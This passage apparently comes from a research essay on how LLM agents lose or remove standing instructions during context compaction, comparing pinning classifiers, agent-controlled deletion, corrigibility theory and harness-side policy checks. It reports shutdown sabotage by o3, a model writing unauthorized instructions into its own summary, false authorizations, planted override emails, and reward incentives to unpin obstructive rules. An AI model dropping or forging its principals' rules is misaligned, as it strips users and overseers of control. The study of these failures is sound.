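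An older study unrelated to pinning found a similar result. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize scientific texts and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, and took the topics that remained in the shortest summaries to be the ones each model treated as most important. The researchers also asked models to rate the importance of the same topics. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the models kept, at 0.33 on average. Some of the mismatch is noise, since a model's ratings often changed between runs while its summaries hardly did. But the correlation was still only 0.50 for GPT-4o, whose ratings were the most stable.

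Using a different model as the compactor may change less than asking a different question. Summaries by models from different companies agreed on what to include about as well as summaries by models from the same family. This result carries over only loosely, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the topics were not instructions. It also doesn't show that asking directly gives better answers, since the direct ratings matched those of human experts only slightly better than the summaries did (0.32 against 0.24). But the direct ratings did differ from the summaries, and a pin step can help just because its mistakes differ from the compactor's.

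### How TypeCompact protects what a classifier finds

Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system around the separate labelling step. It starts from the observation that some kinds of text survive rewording and others don't. They sorted 2,000 lines from public agent configurations into five types, which covered 97% of the content, and their compaction program, TypeCompact, treats each type differently:

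| Type | Example | Share of lines | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Never prescribe contraindicated drugs | 12% | Word for word |
| Procedure | Run the tests before merging | 29% | Word for word |
| Belief | The backend uses HTTPS | 31% | Compressed |
| Preference | Use two-space indentation | 14% | Compressed |
| Episode | Refactored the login module yesterday | 13% | Reduced to a placeholder |

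Only the labelling involves a learned classifier. Ordinary code does the rest, as follows:

1. The classifier labels each line once, when it enters the agent's store, and gives its confidence in the label.
2. The program multiplies the confidence that a line is a constraint by a weight for its source. The weight is 1.5 for the system message, 1 for the user and 0.6 for a retrieved document. If the result passes a threshold, the program protects the line. It also protects lines on which the classifier abstains, and lines that are clearly procedures.
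3. For each protected constraint, the program records a short check phrase, made up of the negation and the thing it applies to.
4. The program removes duplicates and adds up the length of the protected lines. If they don't fit the budget, it returns an "unsafe" result and does not choose among them.
5. If they do fit, the program shares out the remaining space among beliefs, preferences and episodes.
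6. A verifier searches the output for every check phrase. It restores any constraint that is missing, or returns "unsafe" if there is no room.

On the few configurations with an unusually high density of rules and procedures, TypeCompact refused 28% of the time. These refusals matter because, without the verifier, the same runs reported perfect retention while dropping an average of 57% of the constraints they should have kept.

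TypeCompact kept 100% of constraints at half the original length, 95% at a quarter and 80% at a tenth. After five rounds, it still kept 96% of constraints, while Sonnet's own summaries kept only 10%. To keep the constraints, TypeCompact dropped about half of the beliefs and preferences in the first halving.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the test counted only the constraints that the classifier had labelled as such. The program copies exactly those lines, so the result holds "by construction", as the paper acknowledges. If the classifier mislabelled "Patient is allergic to penicillin" as a belief, the program could drop the line during compression and still score 100%, because the test would not count it.

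To estimate how many constraints the classifier misses, Zerhoudi and colleagues had an independent annotator label the 200 lines by hand. GPT-5.4-mini found 88% of the annotator's constraints (its recall), and the annotator agreed with 77% of the lines it called constraints. The recall figures in the labelling test are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the 200 lines probably contained only about 30 constraints. With so few, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from the low 70s to the mid 90s in percentage terms.

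If recall is 88% and the code keeps everything on the list, the other 12% of the rules survive only if compression happens to keep them. If half do, as beliefs did, the loss after one round is about 6%, far less than the 47% that Sonnet lost. The remaining errors are all errors of selection, as expected from the regress argument.

These errors showed up in a medical test of 200 scenarios, in which an agent had to proceed or refuse based on official American drug warnings. TypeCompact, using an improved classifier, preserved the relevant text in 95.5% of scenarios, compared with 81% for Sonnet's summaries, and its nine failures were all warnings that the classifier had missed. Truncation, which just keeps the beginning of the text, preserved it in 93.5%, a statistical tie with TypeCompact, perhaps because the decisive warnings tended to come early. The agents' decisions differed less than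 the preservation rates, with 97% correct under TypeCompact, 92.5% with Sonnet's summaries and 98% with truncation.

TypeCompact did better than truncation in two customer-service tests. Agents completed 38% of retail tasks with TypeCompact and 29% with truncation, though TypeCompact's version of the policy was much longer. On airline tasks, agents completed 26.5% with TypeCompact and 15% with truncation, even though TypeCompact's version was slightly shorter.

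### Rules phrased as facts

One reply to premise 3 was that a model doesn't need to forecast anything, because it can often recognize a standing instruction from its wording. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the limits of this by writing each of 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms, so that the correct label was known in advance. The language-model classifiers found every rule written as a command, as a conditional or in the passive. GPT-5.4-mini found 62% of the rules written as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A list of search patterns for words like "never" found none of these statements.

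Such statements are common where mistakes are dangerous. They made up about half of 564 safety sentences from American drug labels and 61% of a small set of contract clauses, while commands made up less than a quarter of each set. Commands are more typical in code repositories, where recognizing the wording works well.

The repair, called SafetyMargin, asks what could go wrong if the line were missing. For a line *i* and the actions *a* that an agent in that field might take, the definition is:

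margin(*i*) = the largest value, over all *a*, of P(unsafe | *a*, without *i*) − P(unsafe | *a*, with *i*)

An agent treating an infection may well prescribe amoxicillin and harm the patient if the allergy line is missing, but it will probably choose another drug if the line is present, so the line's margin is large. Removing a line about indentation makes no action more dangerous, so its margin is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini reads the line and estimates the margin as a single score between 0 and 1, without calculating each probability. The system treats any line that scores above 0.5 as a constraint.

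On rules phrased as statements, recall rose from 62% to 90%. On the easier forms it fell by 4 to 10 points, so the average across all four forms improved only from 91% to 93%. This is the cleanest evidence that the question matters, since the model and the lines were the same and the amount of text hardly differed. It also complicates the reply to premise 3, because for rules that look like facts, the model did better when its prompt made it think about future actions than when it could go by the wording. Forecasting is sometimes necessary, and models can do more of it than a compaction prompt gets them to do.

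### Twenty instructions

At 88% recall, the classifier is likely to miss at least one rule when an agent has many. The 50 configurations in the main compaction test contained about 12 constraints each, and the classifier found 22 in the retail policy alone. If an agent has 20 standing instructions and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the chance that the classifier pins all 20 is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%.

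| Recall | Instructions missed, on average | Chance of pinning all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 7.6 | 0.007% |
| 88% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Recall would have to be about 99.5% for a 90% chance of pinning all 20 instructions, and none of the classifiers or extractors comes close. The compactor may still keep an instruction that wasn't pinned, and losing one may never matter. But a user who believes everything important is pinned will usually be wrong about at least one instruction.

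Average recall doesn't show how much a classifier's results depend on wording. Suppose ten of the 20 instructions are commands and ten are statements of fact. A plain classifier that finds every command and 62% of the statements has an average recall of 81%, but its chance of finding all 20 is under 1%. SafetyMargin, which finds 90% of the statements and about 94% of the commands, would have a 19% chance. If all 20 were commands, SafetyMargin would be the worse choice, because its chance of finding them all would be 29%, while the plain classifier made no errors on commands in the test. A designer who doesn't know the mix could run both and pin whatever either selects. In the mixed case, that gives at least a 35% chance of finding all 20, but it also adds more unnecessary pins.

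### Which errors the two decisions share

Premise 3 is true of some instructions and false of others. A pin step that reads each message on arrival avoids errors caused by a long history or a tight limit, and these errors seem to account for most of what compactors lose when a rule is explicit. It can also avoid errors of wording. Two annotators checked compressed rules by hand and judged that 28% of those the automatic test had passed were weaker than the original, mostly because a qualifier was missing. A harness that copies the original sentence can't make this mistake, but the extractor by Wang and colleagues can, because it restates each rule in a new sentence.

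Rules phrased as facts are hard to recognize in both decisions unless the prompt is designed to find them. Implicit rules are even harder. If a user twice moves a file that the agent saved in the wrong folder, the agent could infer a rule but would have no sentence to pin. Chen concedes that pinning works only for constraints that someone could quote, and the extractor's prompt excludes one-off corrections. A compactor may handle implicit rules better, since it can write "the user wants reports in the shared folder" even if the user never said so.

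No choice of prompt or model can remove the errors that come from events that have not happened yet. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) models an agent's memory as a series of decisions under uncertainty, in which the information that reveals whether a decision was right arrives only afterward. *MemSIF* (2026) scored each passage in long dialogues for importance when it first appeared and again once a later question was known. Of the passage-question pairs in which the passage turned out to be critical, 42% involved a passage that had looked unimportant at first. These passages were needed to answer questions and were not instructions, and an explicit prohibition is easier to recognize because its wording makes clear that it will apply later. But "Maria is on leave until Monday" becomes a constraint only when the agent starts assigning work to Maria.

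Deciding on arrival is a disadvantage for a line like that, because nothing has happened yet to make it important. When a compactor runs an hour later, the context may already show that Maria is on the project. An agent that pins only on arrival can't use this information, but one that pins only at compaction has to find the line in a hundred thousand tokens.

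## Whether an agent that can remove its own pins is still corrigible

The arithmetic so far assumes that pins are permanent, but in a long session they can't all be. Pins take up room, some protect lines that were never rules, and others go out of date, as "Maria is on leave until Monday" does on Monday. The acting model is the obvious candidate to remove them because it has followed the whole conversation. But this would also let it unpin instructions that its user still wants in force.

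### What agents can already delete

Several research systems give the acting model this kind of power over its own context. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models two tools for managing long coding sessions. One replaces a stretch of history with a summary that the model writes, and the other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The system message says that "standing instructions must survive both", but no code checks whether they do. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) also relies on a prompt, which tells the model to delete messages it no longer needs but adds, "do not delete everything or overuse the deletion tool".

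Other systems leave even more to the model. In SPELL, a programming language from O'Connor's *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (2026), the model writes a program whose source code is also the model's context. A "prune" marker deletes earlier parts of the program, and a "persist" marker keeps a value computed from something the model is deleting, such as ten lines from a thousand-line file. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) copy the context into an ordinary file, which the model edits with shell commands. Every change takes effect at the model's next step.

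In *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025), MemAct learns to edit its context by reinforcement learning. It tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. MemAct can delete numbered records, each holding a past action and its result, and write a note in their place. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes VISTA, which shows the model the size and age of each block of its context and lets it archive blocks or delete them permanently. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) is much stricter and lets the model set aside only the results of its tool calls.

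| System | What the model can remove | What the code keeps |
|---|---|---|
| CTXAgent | History after the system message | The system message |
| SPELL | Any earlier part of its program | No particular text |
| Context Language Models | Anything in the context file | No particular text |
| MemAct | Its past actions, their results and its own notes | Text outside those records |
| VISTA | Blocks of context, recoverably or for good | Blocks that the message protocol requires |
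| Franke's harness | Tool results, always recoverably | User, system and assistant messages |

Only code can make a pin binding, so what the code keeps in context matters more than any request in the prompt. O'Connor's formal account treats the harness as a function that takes the agent's current state and the model's output and returns the next state. Roughly, the harness imposes a fixed policy if some next states are unreachable whatever the model outputs. Pinning a rule imposes a fixed policy in this sense because it makes every context without that rule unreachable. SPELL aims to have no fixed policy. A model using it can keep a rule for a whole session only by choosing to keep it at every step.

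Claude Opus 5.5 completed Busch and colleagues' main sessions for 43% less money with its two tools than without them, and its score hardly changed. But the agent doesn't need any power over the user's instructions to get most of these savings. In a debugging case that Franke describes, the agent ended with a context of about 232,000 tokens, compared with 912,000 when the harness kept everything. Both runs passed the main test, and the user's messages stayed intact throughout. This was a single pair of runs, but the result probably generalizes, because logs and web pages are much longer than rules.

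When models have no motive to drop a rule, the better ones seem to use control over their context responsibly. Busch and colleagues put standing rules, such as ending every reply with a set reference line, in sessions of 101 to 115 turns. Six of the seven models obeyed in more than 99% of their replies, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which compacted its context about eight times per session. Muse Wonder obeyed in only 83%, but pruning doesn't explain this, since it obeyed in 78% without the tools. On harder sessions, the models obeyed in 80% to 99% of replies.

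These figures are far better than the 17% retention that Wang and colleagues measured, but the rule was also easier to keep. Every reply that obeyed it added another copy of the reference line to the context, whereas obeying a prohibition adds no copy of it. Shao and colleagues ran a similarly easy test, in which the input marked some lines to keep word for word and others to delete. Before any tuning, Qwen3.6-27B kept 97.6% of the lines marked to keep.

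None of these studies tested whether a model would remove an instruction that stood in its way. Without direct evidence on unpinning, the rest of the argument depends on theory and on evidence about related behaviour.

### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the idea in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They ask four things of such a system:

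- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

For a deployed agent, the user and the operator take the place of the programmers. The requirement about self-modification fits context editing closely. Removing a rule doesn't change the model's weights, but at the next step the model works only from what this step has left in the context, so an agent that edits its context is in effect writing instructions for its successor.

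Only some pinned instructions let a principal correct the agent. If an agent unpins a rule about two-space indentation, its user gets untidy code and can complain. But Yue's instruction, "Don't action until I tell you to", reserved a decision for her and gave her a chance to step in before any mail was gone. Instructions to stay under a spending limit or to report before continuing also protect the principal's control. An agent that removes one of these weakens that control as well as making a mistake about the task.

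The 2015 paper also shows how an agent can lose a safety mechanism without opposing it. One proposal adjusts the agent's goals so that it doesn't care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Such an agent won't interfere with the button, but it has no reason to give the new systems it builds the same shutdown behaviour, and would leave it out if that saved effort. Similarly, an agent that is merely indifferent to a pinned rule has a reason to unpin it whenever its context is nearly full, because removing the rule would free space.

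### Error, obstruction and planted text

Suppose Yue's agent had pinned her instruction and could also unpin it. It might do so by mistake. If she approved the deletion of ten newsletters, the agent might take this as approval for the whole inbox and remove her instruction because it seemed to no longer apply. The agent would still be corrigible in its disposition, since it wouldn't be resisting her and would presumably restore the instruction if she objected. But until she noticed, she would have no more control over it than over an agent that had removed the instruction on purpose.

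The agent is also unlikely to discover the error, since nothing prompts it to look for a rule it has lost. Unintentional errors like this may be fairly common in agents that prune eagerly. O'Connor lists overuse of pruning as a possible reason agents using SPELL solved fewer tasks in some tests than agents in an ordinary harness. Zhang and colleagues found that even strong models of 2025 sometimes lost track of their work after editing their context, which is one reason they trained a model to edit its own context.

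An agent might instead judge that the instruction obstructs the task. If it has hundreds of messages to sort and Yue is slow to answer, the approval rule may be the only thing keeping it from emptying the inbox. Removing the rule for this reason is incorrigible, even if the agent believes Yue will like the result, because the rule existed so that she could make that decision herself.

Models sometimes act against controls they have been told to respect. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access after the model failed in ways earlier tests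 had not revealed, and later restored limited access.

Shao and colleagues give a second-hand account of a case closer to unpinning. They cite a September 2026 OpenAI report on a model that inserted unauthorized instructions into its own compaction summary, which then affected its work. This is evidence that a model can change the instructions it will later follow. But the model added instructions, which doesn't show that it would have removed a pinned one.

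Unpinning can also split a violation into two steps that each look harmless. An agent that deletes mail while the approval rule is in its context plainly breaks the rule. If it removes the rule first and deletes the mail an hour later, the first step looks like routine pruning, and nothing in its context forbids the second. Chen's experiments suggest that this difference affects models' behavior, since the models never broke a rule that was in context but often broke one that compaction had removed.

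The remaining cause is planted text, such as an email in the inbox claiming that Yue has withdrawn her approval rule. If the agent believes the email, it accepts a correction from someone who is not one of its principals. Making the agent more compliant would make this problem worse. Shao and colleagues warn that an editable context gives planted instructions another way to persist from one step to the next. In their system, the labels that show who said what are part of the same editable file, so the agent might have no trustworthy record to check the claim against.

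All of these cases look the same in a log, because each is a call to the unpinning tool. Asking the agent for its reason doesn't reliably distinguish them either, since the answer will be that the user approved whether the model misread an approval or invented one.

### When training rewards removal

A model that learns context editing by reinforcement learning will learn whichever edits lead to higher rewards. Suppose that removing a pinned rule raises the model's average task reward by *g*, because it can finish tasks that the rule would have slowed or blocked. Suppose also that a grader catches the removal with probability *p* and then imposes a penalty of size *L*. Training favours unpinning when

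*g* > *p* × *L*

With *g* = 1, *p* = 0.03 and *L* = 20, the expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain, so training favours removing the rule even though the penalty is twenty times the gain. These numbers are illustrative. With the other values unchanged, training would stop favouring removal if the grader caught more than 5% of cases or if the penalty rose above about 33.

Neither of the published training schemes has a penalty for losing an instruction, so *L* is effectively zero. Zhang and colleagues give MemAct a reward of 1 for a successful task, −0.1 for breaking an operational limit, such as 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 otherwise. Losing an instruction therefore lowers the reward only if it also makes the task fail. Xu and colleagues describe optional training for VISTA that penalizes a context more than 80% full, invalid calls and archiving that the agent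 immediately reverses.

Shao and colleagues compare successful runs with one another and give extra credit to those that used less computation. They apply this credit specifically to the text in which the model manages its context. They chose not to reward the amount of text removed, because a model might then delete important information to earn the reward. But keeping a rule that has no effect on success still slightly reduces a run's credit, because the rule adds computation.

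However, a rule of 47 tokens, the average length in Chen's tests, takes up less than 0.2% of the 28,000-token limit that Shao and colleagues used in training. The work a rule creates is probably a stronger incentive to remove it. An agent limited to 40 steps could use up all of them if it had to ask before every deletion, and in automated training there may be nobody to answer. Shao and colleagues were training agents to search for information, where few such rules apply. The incentive would matter more if a developer used similar rewards for an agent that handles email or money.

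A grader that checks only the outcome will also catch few removals. Salle and colleagues found that many lost rules never become relevant again, so their absence doesn't affect the outcome. If the harness logged every removal for the grader to check, *p* could be close to 1, and a penalty only slightly larger than the gain would be enough. But penalizing every removal would train the agent to keep rules that its user had withdrawn. To avoid this, the grader would have to judge which instructions were still in force, so the regress of judges would recur in training.

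The agent could also get around a pin without removing it, for example by leaving the approval rule in place and falsely writing beside it that the user has approved. Chu found that summaries occasionally contain false authorizations even when the model hasn't been trained to produce them. If a grader catches these less often than removals, training will favour false authorizations.

The inequality describes an incentive and doesn't predict what a given model will do. A model might learn elsewhere in its training never to discard a user's instructions, and apply this to pins whatever the rewards. Aran Nayebi's 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a formal version of this priority. It ranks deference to people, and preserving their access to the off switch, strictly above the task, so no task gain can outweigh them, however large *g* becomes. The guarantee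 weakens as errors in the agent's learned values grow. For the guarantee to cover unpinning, the agent would also have to recognize that a particular line of text was part of how its principals control it.

### Why an agent might prefer to ask

An agent that shares its user's goals can have a reason of its own to leave the decision to the user. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed this in *The Off-Switch Game*, published in 2017. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the person decide whether to allow the action or switch it off. If the person knows *U* and decides correctly, then

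E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might turn out either well or badly.

For a pinned rule, waiting means asking the user whether to remove it. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that the user no longer needs the rule. Removing it is worth 1 if the user no longer needs it and −2 if the user still does. Removing the rule without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, while keeping it is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8, because the user permits the removal only when it helps. So an agent that is fairly confident should still ask. Asking remains better if the user gives the wrong answer less than a third of the time.

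How much of this carries over depends partly on what the agent values and how uncertain it is. In the game, the robot's payoff is the person's own benefit. An agent trained to value only task success has no such reason to ask, since the user might refuse. The robot must also be uncertain, and compaction can remove uncertainty that the agent ought to have. In the inbox experiment, a summary turned a request for suggestions into an order to delete. An agent working from such a summary may see nothing to ask its user.

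The user must also be available and well enough informed to answer. In the example, asking stops being worthwhile if the delay lowers the payoff by more than 0.4, as it might when an agent works overnight. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) shows that when a robot knows things that a person doesn't, it sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is rational and the robot fully shares their goals. An agent that has read thousands of messages on its user's behalf will often know things that the user doesn't.

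The greatest difference is that the game assumes the robot always knows the person can intervene, whereas the instruction to wait was a sentence in the context of Yue's agent. Once such a sentence is gone, the agent no longer sees a choice between acting and waiting, so the argument for waiting can't influence it.

### The case for removable pins

Corrigibility also provides a strong argument for letting an agent remove its own pins, because principals change their minds. Suppose Yue tells the agent on Monday to ask before deleting mail, then says on Tuesday that it may delete promotional mail without asking. If the agent can't drop Monday's rule, it will either keep asking or face two conflicting instructions, with the harness protecting the older one. A corrigible agent is supposed to accept changes, and a permanent pin makes it resist them by giving a person's earlier instructions authority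 over their later ones.

People rarely revoke an instruction explicitly. They say "fine, go ahead" and expect the agent to understand which restrictions no longer apply. Many instructions lapse without any remark because the task they belonged to is finished. The user may not even know what the agent has pinned. Someone has to work out which instruction a remark revokes, and the model is well placed to do this because it took part in the conversation.

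Permanent pins would also make selection errors permanent, and classifiers like those Zerhoudi and colleagues tested label some ordinary lines as constraints. An agent that can't remove mistaken pins will accumulate more of them as it works. In VISTA, an agent that exceeds its context limit can't use its ordinary tools until it clears some space, so in a similar design with permanent pins, enough useless ones could stop the work altogether. A malicious rule would be worse, because once an attacker got it pinned, the harness would preserve it.

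Paul Christiano's view of corrigibility further supports the case. His 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, describes AI systems that help their overseers stay informed, correct mistakes and remain in effective control. Such a system would not need a separate prohibition against undermining its overseers, because it would understand that they want to keep control and would want to preserve it for them. Christiano also expects it to help repair flaws in its own corrigibility, so a system that starts out corrigible enough should become more so over time.

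An agent of this kind could safely be allowed to unpin its own rules. It would drop Monday's rule when Yue withdrew it, keep a rule that merely slowed it down, and ask her when it was unsure. A harness that forbade removals would only make it less responsive to her. The harness also wouldn't offer much protection against an agent with worse motives. A pin keeps a rule visible but doesn't enforce it, so an agent determined to delete the mail could still do so.

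This suggests that letting an agent remove its own pins is safe only if the agent hardly needs them. An agent that cares enough about its principals' control to be trusted with removing pins would presumably follow their instructions without pins, while one that doesn't care enough will remove the pins that matter most.

The main reason for having pins, which the dilemma leaves out, is that a well-meaning agent still forgets. It can't follow an instruction that has disappeared from its context. Removable pins would still help, because a compactor could no longer lose a rule just by leaving it out. The agent would have to remove the rule in a separate action, while the rule was still in its context.

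How much removable pins would help depends on how often the agent reconsiders them. Suppose, for illustration, that each time the agent reviews a valid pin, it has an independent 2% chance of removing it by mistake. If it reviews all its pins at each of 20 compactions, a given rule has a 67% chance of staying pinned. If it reviews a pin only when the user says something relevant to it, perhaps three times in a session, the chance is 94%. Frequent reviews therefore bring back the original problem of losing rules over repeated compactions.

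The power to unpin therefore doesn't by itself make an agent incorrigible, but it does make the principals' control depend on the agent judging correctly at every review. If an agent of the kind Christiano describes knows that it sometimes misjudges instructions, it should prefer not to remove important pins on its own authority, because it wants its overseers to stay in control. It might welcome a harness that let it add pins but left removals to a person.

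Because instructions change, principals must be able to revoke a pin, but this doesn't mean the agent must be able to do so without them. Remarks like "fine, go ahead" are difficult because the user may have revoked a rule without naming it, and the agent's interpretation is the only evidence that they did. Asking about every such remark would make the agent tiresome to work with, but if it never asks, it will sometimes do something the user still wanted to forbid, such as deleting their mail.

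## Taking the decision away from the model

In every design so far, a model decides which text to protect or when to stop protecting it. Two other kinds of design don't rely on a model for this while the agent is running. In one, the harness pins everything that arrives through a certain channel, such as the system message or the user's chat, regardless of its content. In the other, ordinary code checks each tool call against the rule, so it matters less whether the rule is still in the context.

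### Pinning by source

To pin text by source, a harness needs only a record of who or what each piece of text came from. Because the harness assembles the context, it can keep this record without interpreting the text. If it pins every message from the user, it pins "don't action until I tell you to" along with everything else Yue typed. The model can't overlook the instruction at this stage, because it doesn't choose what to pin. A person, usually the harness's developer, has decided in advance to protect the user's messages, and code applies that decision.

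Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, sets out what such a harness has to guarantee. Every trusted policy that applies to the agent's next step must be in the context and must still mean what it originally meant. This can fail in three ways:

- **Eviction.** The policy is no longer in the context.
- **Weakening.** The policy survives in words that permit more than the original did. For example, "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes "cleanup artifacts when appropriate".
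- **Misbinding.** The words survive but now apply to the wrong thing, as when a policy about "this repo" stays in the context after the agent has moved to another repository.

Pinning the original wording prevents eviction and weakening but not misbinding, because the pinned sentence about "this repo" stays the same while its meaning changes. Santos-Grueiro recommends writing policies with fixed identifiers instead of words like "this", although misbinding had the weakest experimental evidence of the failures.

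Santos-Grueiro measured how much a policy's position matters by replaying records of 90 customer-service tasks and five software-repair sessions under the pruning rules of two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands. In the replays, a policy was either in a protected position or among the earliest ordinary messages. Santos-Grueiro checked whether the policy would still have been in the context at each of 1,996 points where the agent was about to respond or act, and also varied the pressure. Pressure is the amount of ordinary text divided by the space available for it, so at a pressure of 1 the text exactly fills the space.

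| Pruning method | Position of the policy | Kept at pressure 0.5 | Kept at pressure 1 | Kept at pressure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, token limit | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoGen, token limit | Ordinary history | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, keeps beginning and end | Ordinary history | 43% | 15% | 1% |
| OpenHands, rolling | Protected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenHands, rolling | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |
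| OpenHands, summarizing | Ordinary history | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The policies in the protected position survived because the frameworks exempt that position from pruning, so the 100% figures confirm how the software works and aren't evidence about models. The figures for ordinary history are more informative, since some policies disappeared before the text had filled half the space. But they don't show how often this happens in practice, because pressure in the original sessions never rose above 0.11 and the replay used recorded message lengths without running the agents again.

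Pinning by source does not protect rules that arrive through an unpinned channel. If the ban on emailing outsiders in Chen's example came from a policy document that the assistant loaded with a tool, a harness that pinned only system and user messages would still prune it. The operator could add that document to the protected sources, but only if they knew about it in advance. Pinning all tool results would defeat the purpose of compaction, because they make up most of the text.

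A protected channel can also carry text from someone else. If Yue pastes an email into the chat, the harness records her as the source, and any instruction in the email gets the same protection as her own.

The harness also pins trivial messages. Suppose a user sends 100 messages of 50 tokens each. Pinning them all takes 5,000 tokens, or 5% of a 100,000-token context, which is probably acceptable. If the user also pastes in a 30,000-token report, the pins take up 35%. The design suits agents that work alone for hours after a few instructions better than long chats full of pasted documents.

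In return, nobody has to work out which pins to remove when the user changes their mind. If Yue says on Tuesday that the agent may delete promotional mail, the harness keeps both Monday's rule to ask first and the new message, in the order she sent them. The model still has to work out what the second message permits, but it can see both when it does.

### When the protected rules don't fit

Even a harness that pins only rules may eventually have more of them than it has room for. Santos-Grueiro handles this by first selecting the active policies, meaning those that could apply to anything the agent might do next. The harness stores each policy as a structured record of who may or may not do what, to which object and under what conditions. Code then compares these records with the actions available to the agent. If *P* is the set of trusted policies, *X* the current state of the system and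 *q* the user's request, the active set is

*A*⁺ = the union, over all actions *α* in *C*(*X*, *q*), of the policies in *P* that apply to *α*

where *C*(*X*, *q*) contains every action that the agent could take in response to the request. For an agent that can read and delete mail, the active set includes every policy about deleting mail, even if the request is only for a list of unread messages. The code doesn't have to forecast what the agent will do, because it includes the policies for every possibility.

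The harness next checks that the complete set of active policies fits in the space reserved for it. If the set fits, the harness copies it into the context word for word before adding anything else. If it doesn't fit, the harness doesn't call the model, and someone can then split the task, provide more space or take over the decision. TypeCompact's "unsafe" result follows the same principle.

Santos-Grueiro tested the check on 48 constructed cases, many of which had too many policies for the space:

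| Method | Continued with active policies missing | Refused to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all policies, no check | 48 | 0 |
| Copy all policies, with check | 0 | 48 |
| Copy active policies, no check | 25 | 0 |
| Copy active policies, no check, some extra space | 20 | 0 |
| Copy active policies, with check | 0 | 25 |

Without the check, exact copying still let the agent continue with incomplete rules in 25 of 48 cases, and extra space helped only a little. Adding the check made the harness refuse in those 25 cases and continue safely in the other 23. Selecting the active policies also mattered, because a harness that had to copy every policy refused every time.

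An earlier version of the paper proposed a defense called SafeContext, which Chen compares to pinning. The revised version makes more modest claims. It describes a fuller design called ControlCapsule, which adds identifiers, an audit record and a check on the agent's actions, but reports no measured advantage for it over exact copying with the check. ControlCapsule's more compact form refused in 27 of the 48 cases, slightly more than the simpler method, because its additions take up space.

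An agent working overnight may do nothing until morning if the harness refuses to continue. But if the harness continues with some of the rules missing, the user may find in the morning that the agent has done something they had forbidden.

### What a protected rule achieves

Chen's tests of Constraint Pinning provide the best evidence that protecting a rule changes what agents do. With the rule pinned, agents committed no violations in the main experiment or in a larger run with five models, where the 95% confidence interval had an upper bound of 1.4%. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

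Pinning didn't make the agents refuse permitted work either. They completed 99% of allowed requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary, uncompacted context. Chen suggests that an explicit pinned rule helps the model tell forbidden requests from allowed ones. In another test, Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones, and the agents still never broke it, so pinning a moderate number of irrelevant rules seems harmless.

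However, these results only measure how well pinning protects a rule once it has been selected. Chen says that the harness extracts rules from the conversation, but the paper neither describes an extractor nor reports how many rules it would find. Each session was built around a rule that Chen had written, and the pinned text was evidently that rule. This sets *m*, the chance that the pin step misses an instruction, to zero in the earlier formula for expected loss. The 0% violation rate is therefore what a harness could achieve if something else had already chosen the right text.

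Santos-Grueiro also reports zero unsafe proposals, across 90 trials with five models. This can't show that protecting the policy worked, because the models also behaved safely in the 20 trials where truncation removed or damaged the policy by design. It also doesn't show that losing a policy is harmless. With no failures in 20 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the tool descriptions contained hints about the policy in every trial. Only 60 of the 90 trials ended with the task safely completed, since 21 produced malformed output and nine ended in needless refusals.

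In a separate comparison in the same paper, models that had lost a policy against revealing a secret field revealed the field in 4 of 24 trials, compared with none of 24 when the policy was present. Losing the policy may therefore cause some harm, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

The paper's appendix also shows that models can break a policy even when the harness preserves it exactly. Three small open-weight models proposed a forbidden action in 40% of 84 runs with the policy pinned, compared with 25% when the harness truncated the context. For six commercial models, the rate was 14% with an exact copy of the policy and 28% under truncation. Santos-Grueiro treats these tests as diagnostic only, and some allowed the model as few as 96 tokens of context. They still give reason to doubt that every model will match the clean record in Chen's tests.

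Pinning also doesn't settle who can withdraw a rule. Chen found that when the context contained a false claim of operator authority to override a pinned rule, violations rose from zero to 17%, and stating the pin's origin beside it reduced this only to 10%. The model receives the rule, the statement of its origin and the false claim as one stream of text, and anyone who can add to that stream can claim to be the operator. The harness has information about where each piece came from, but can pass it to the model only by adding more text.

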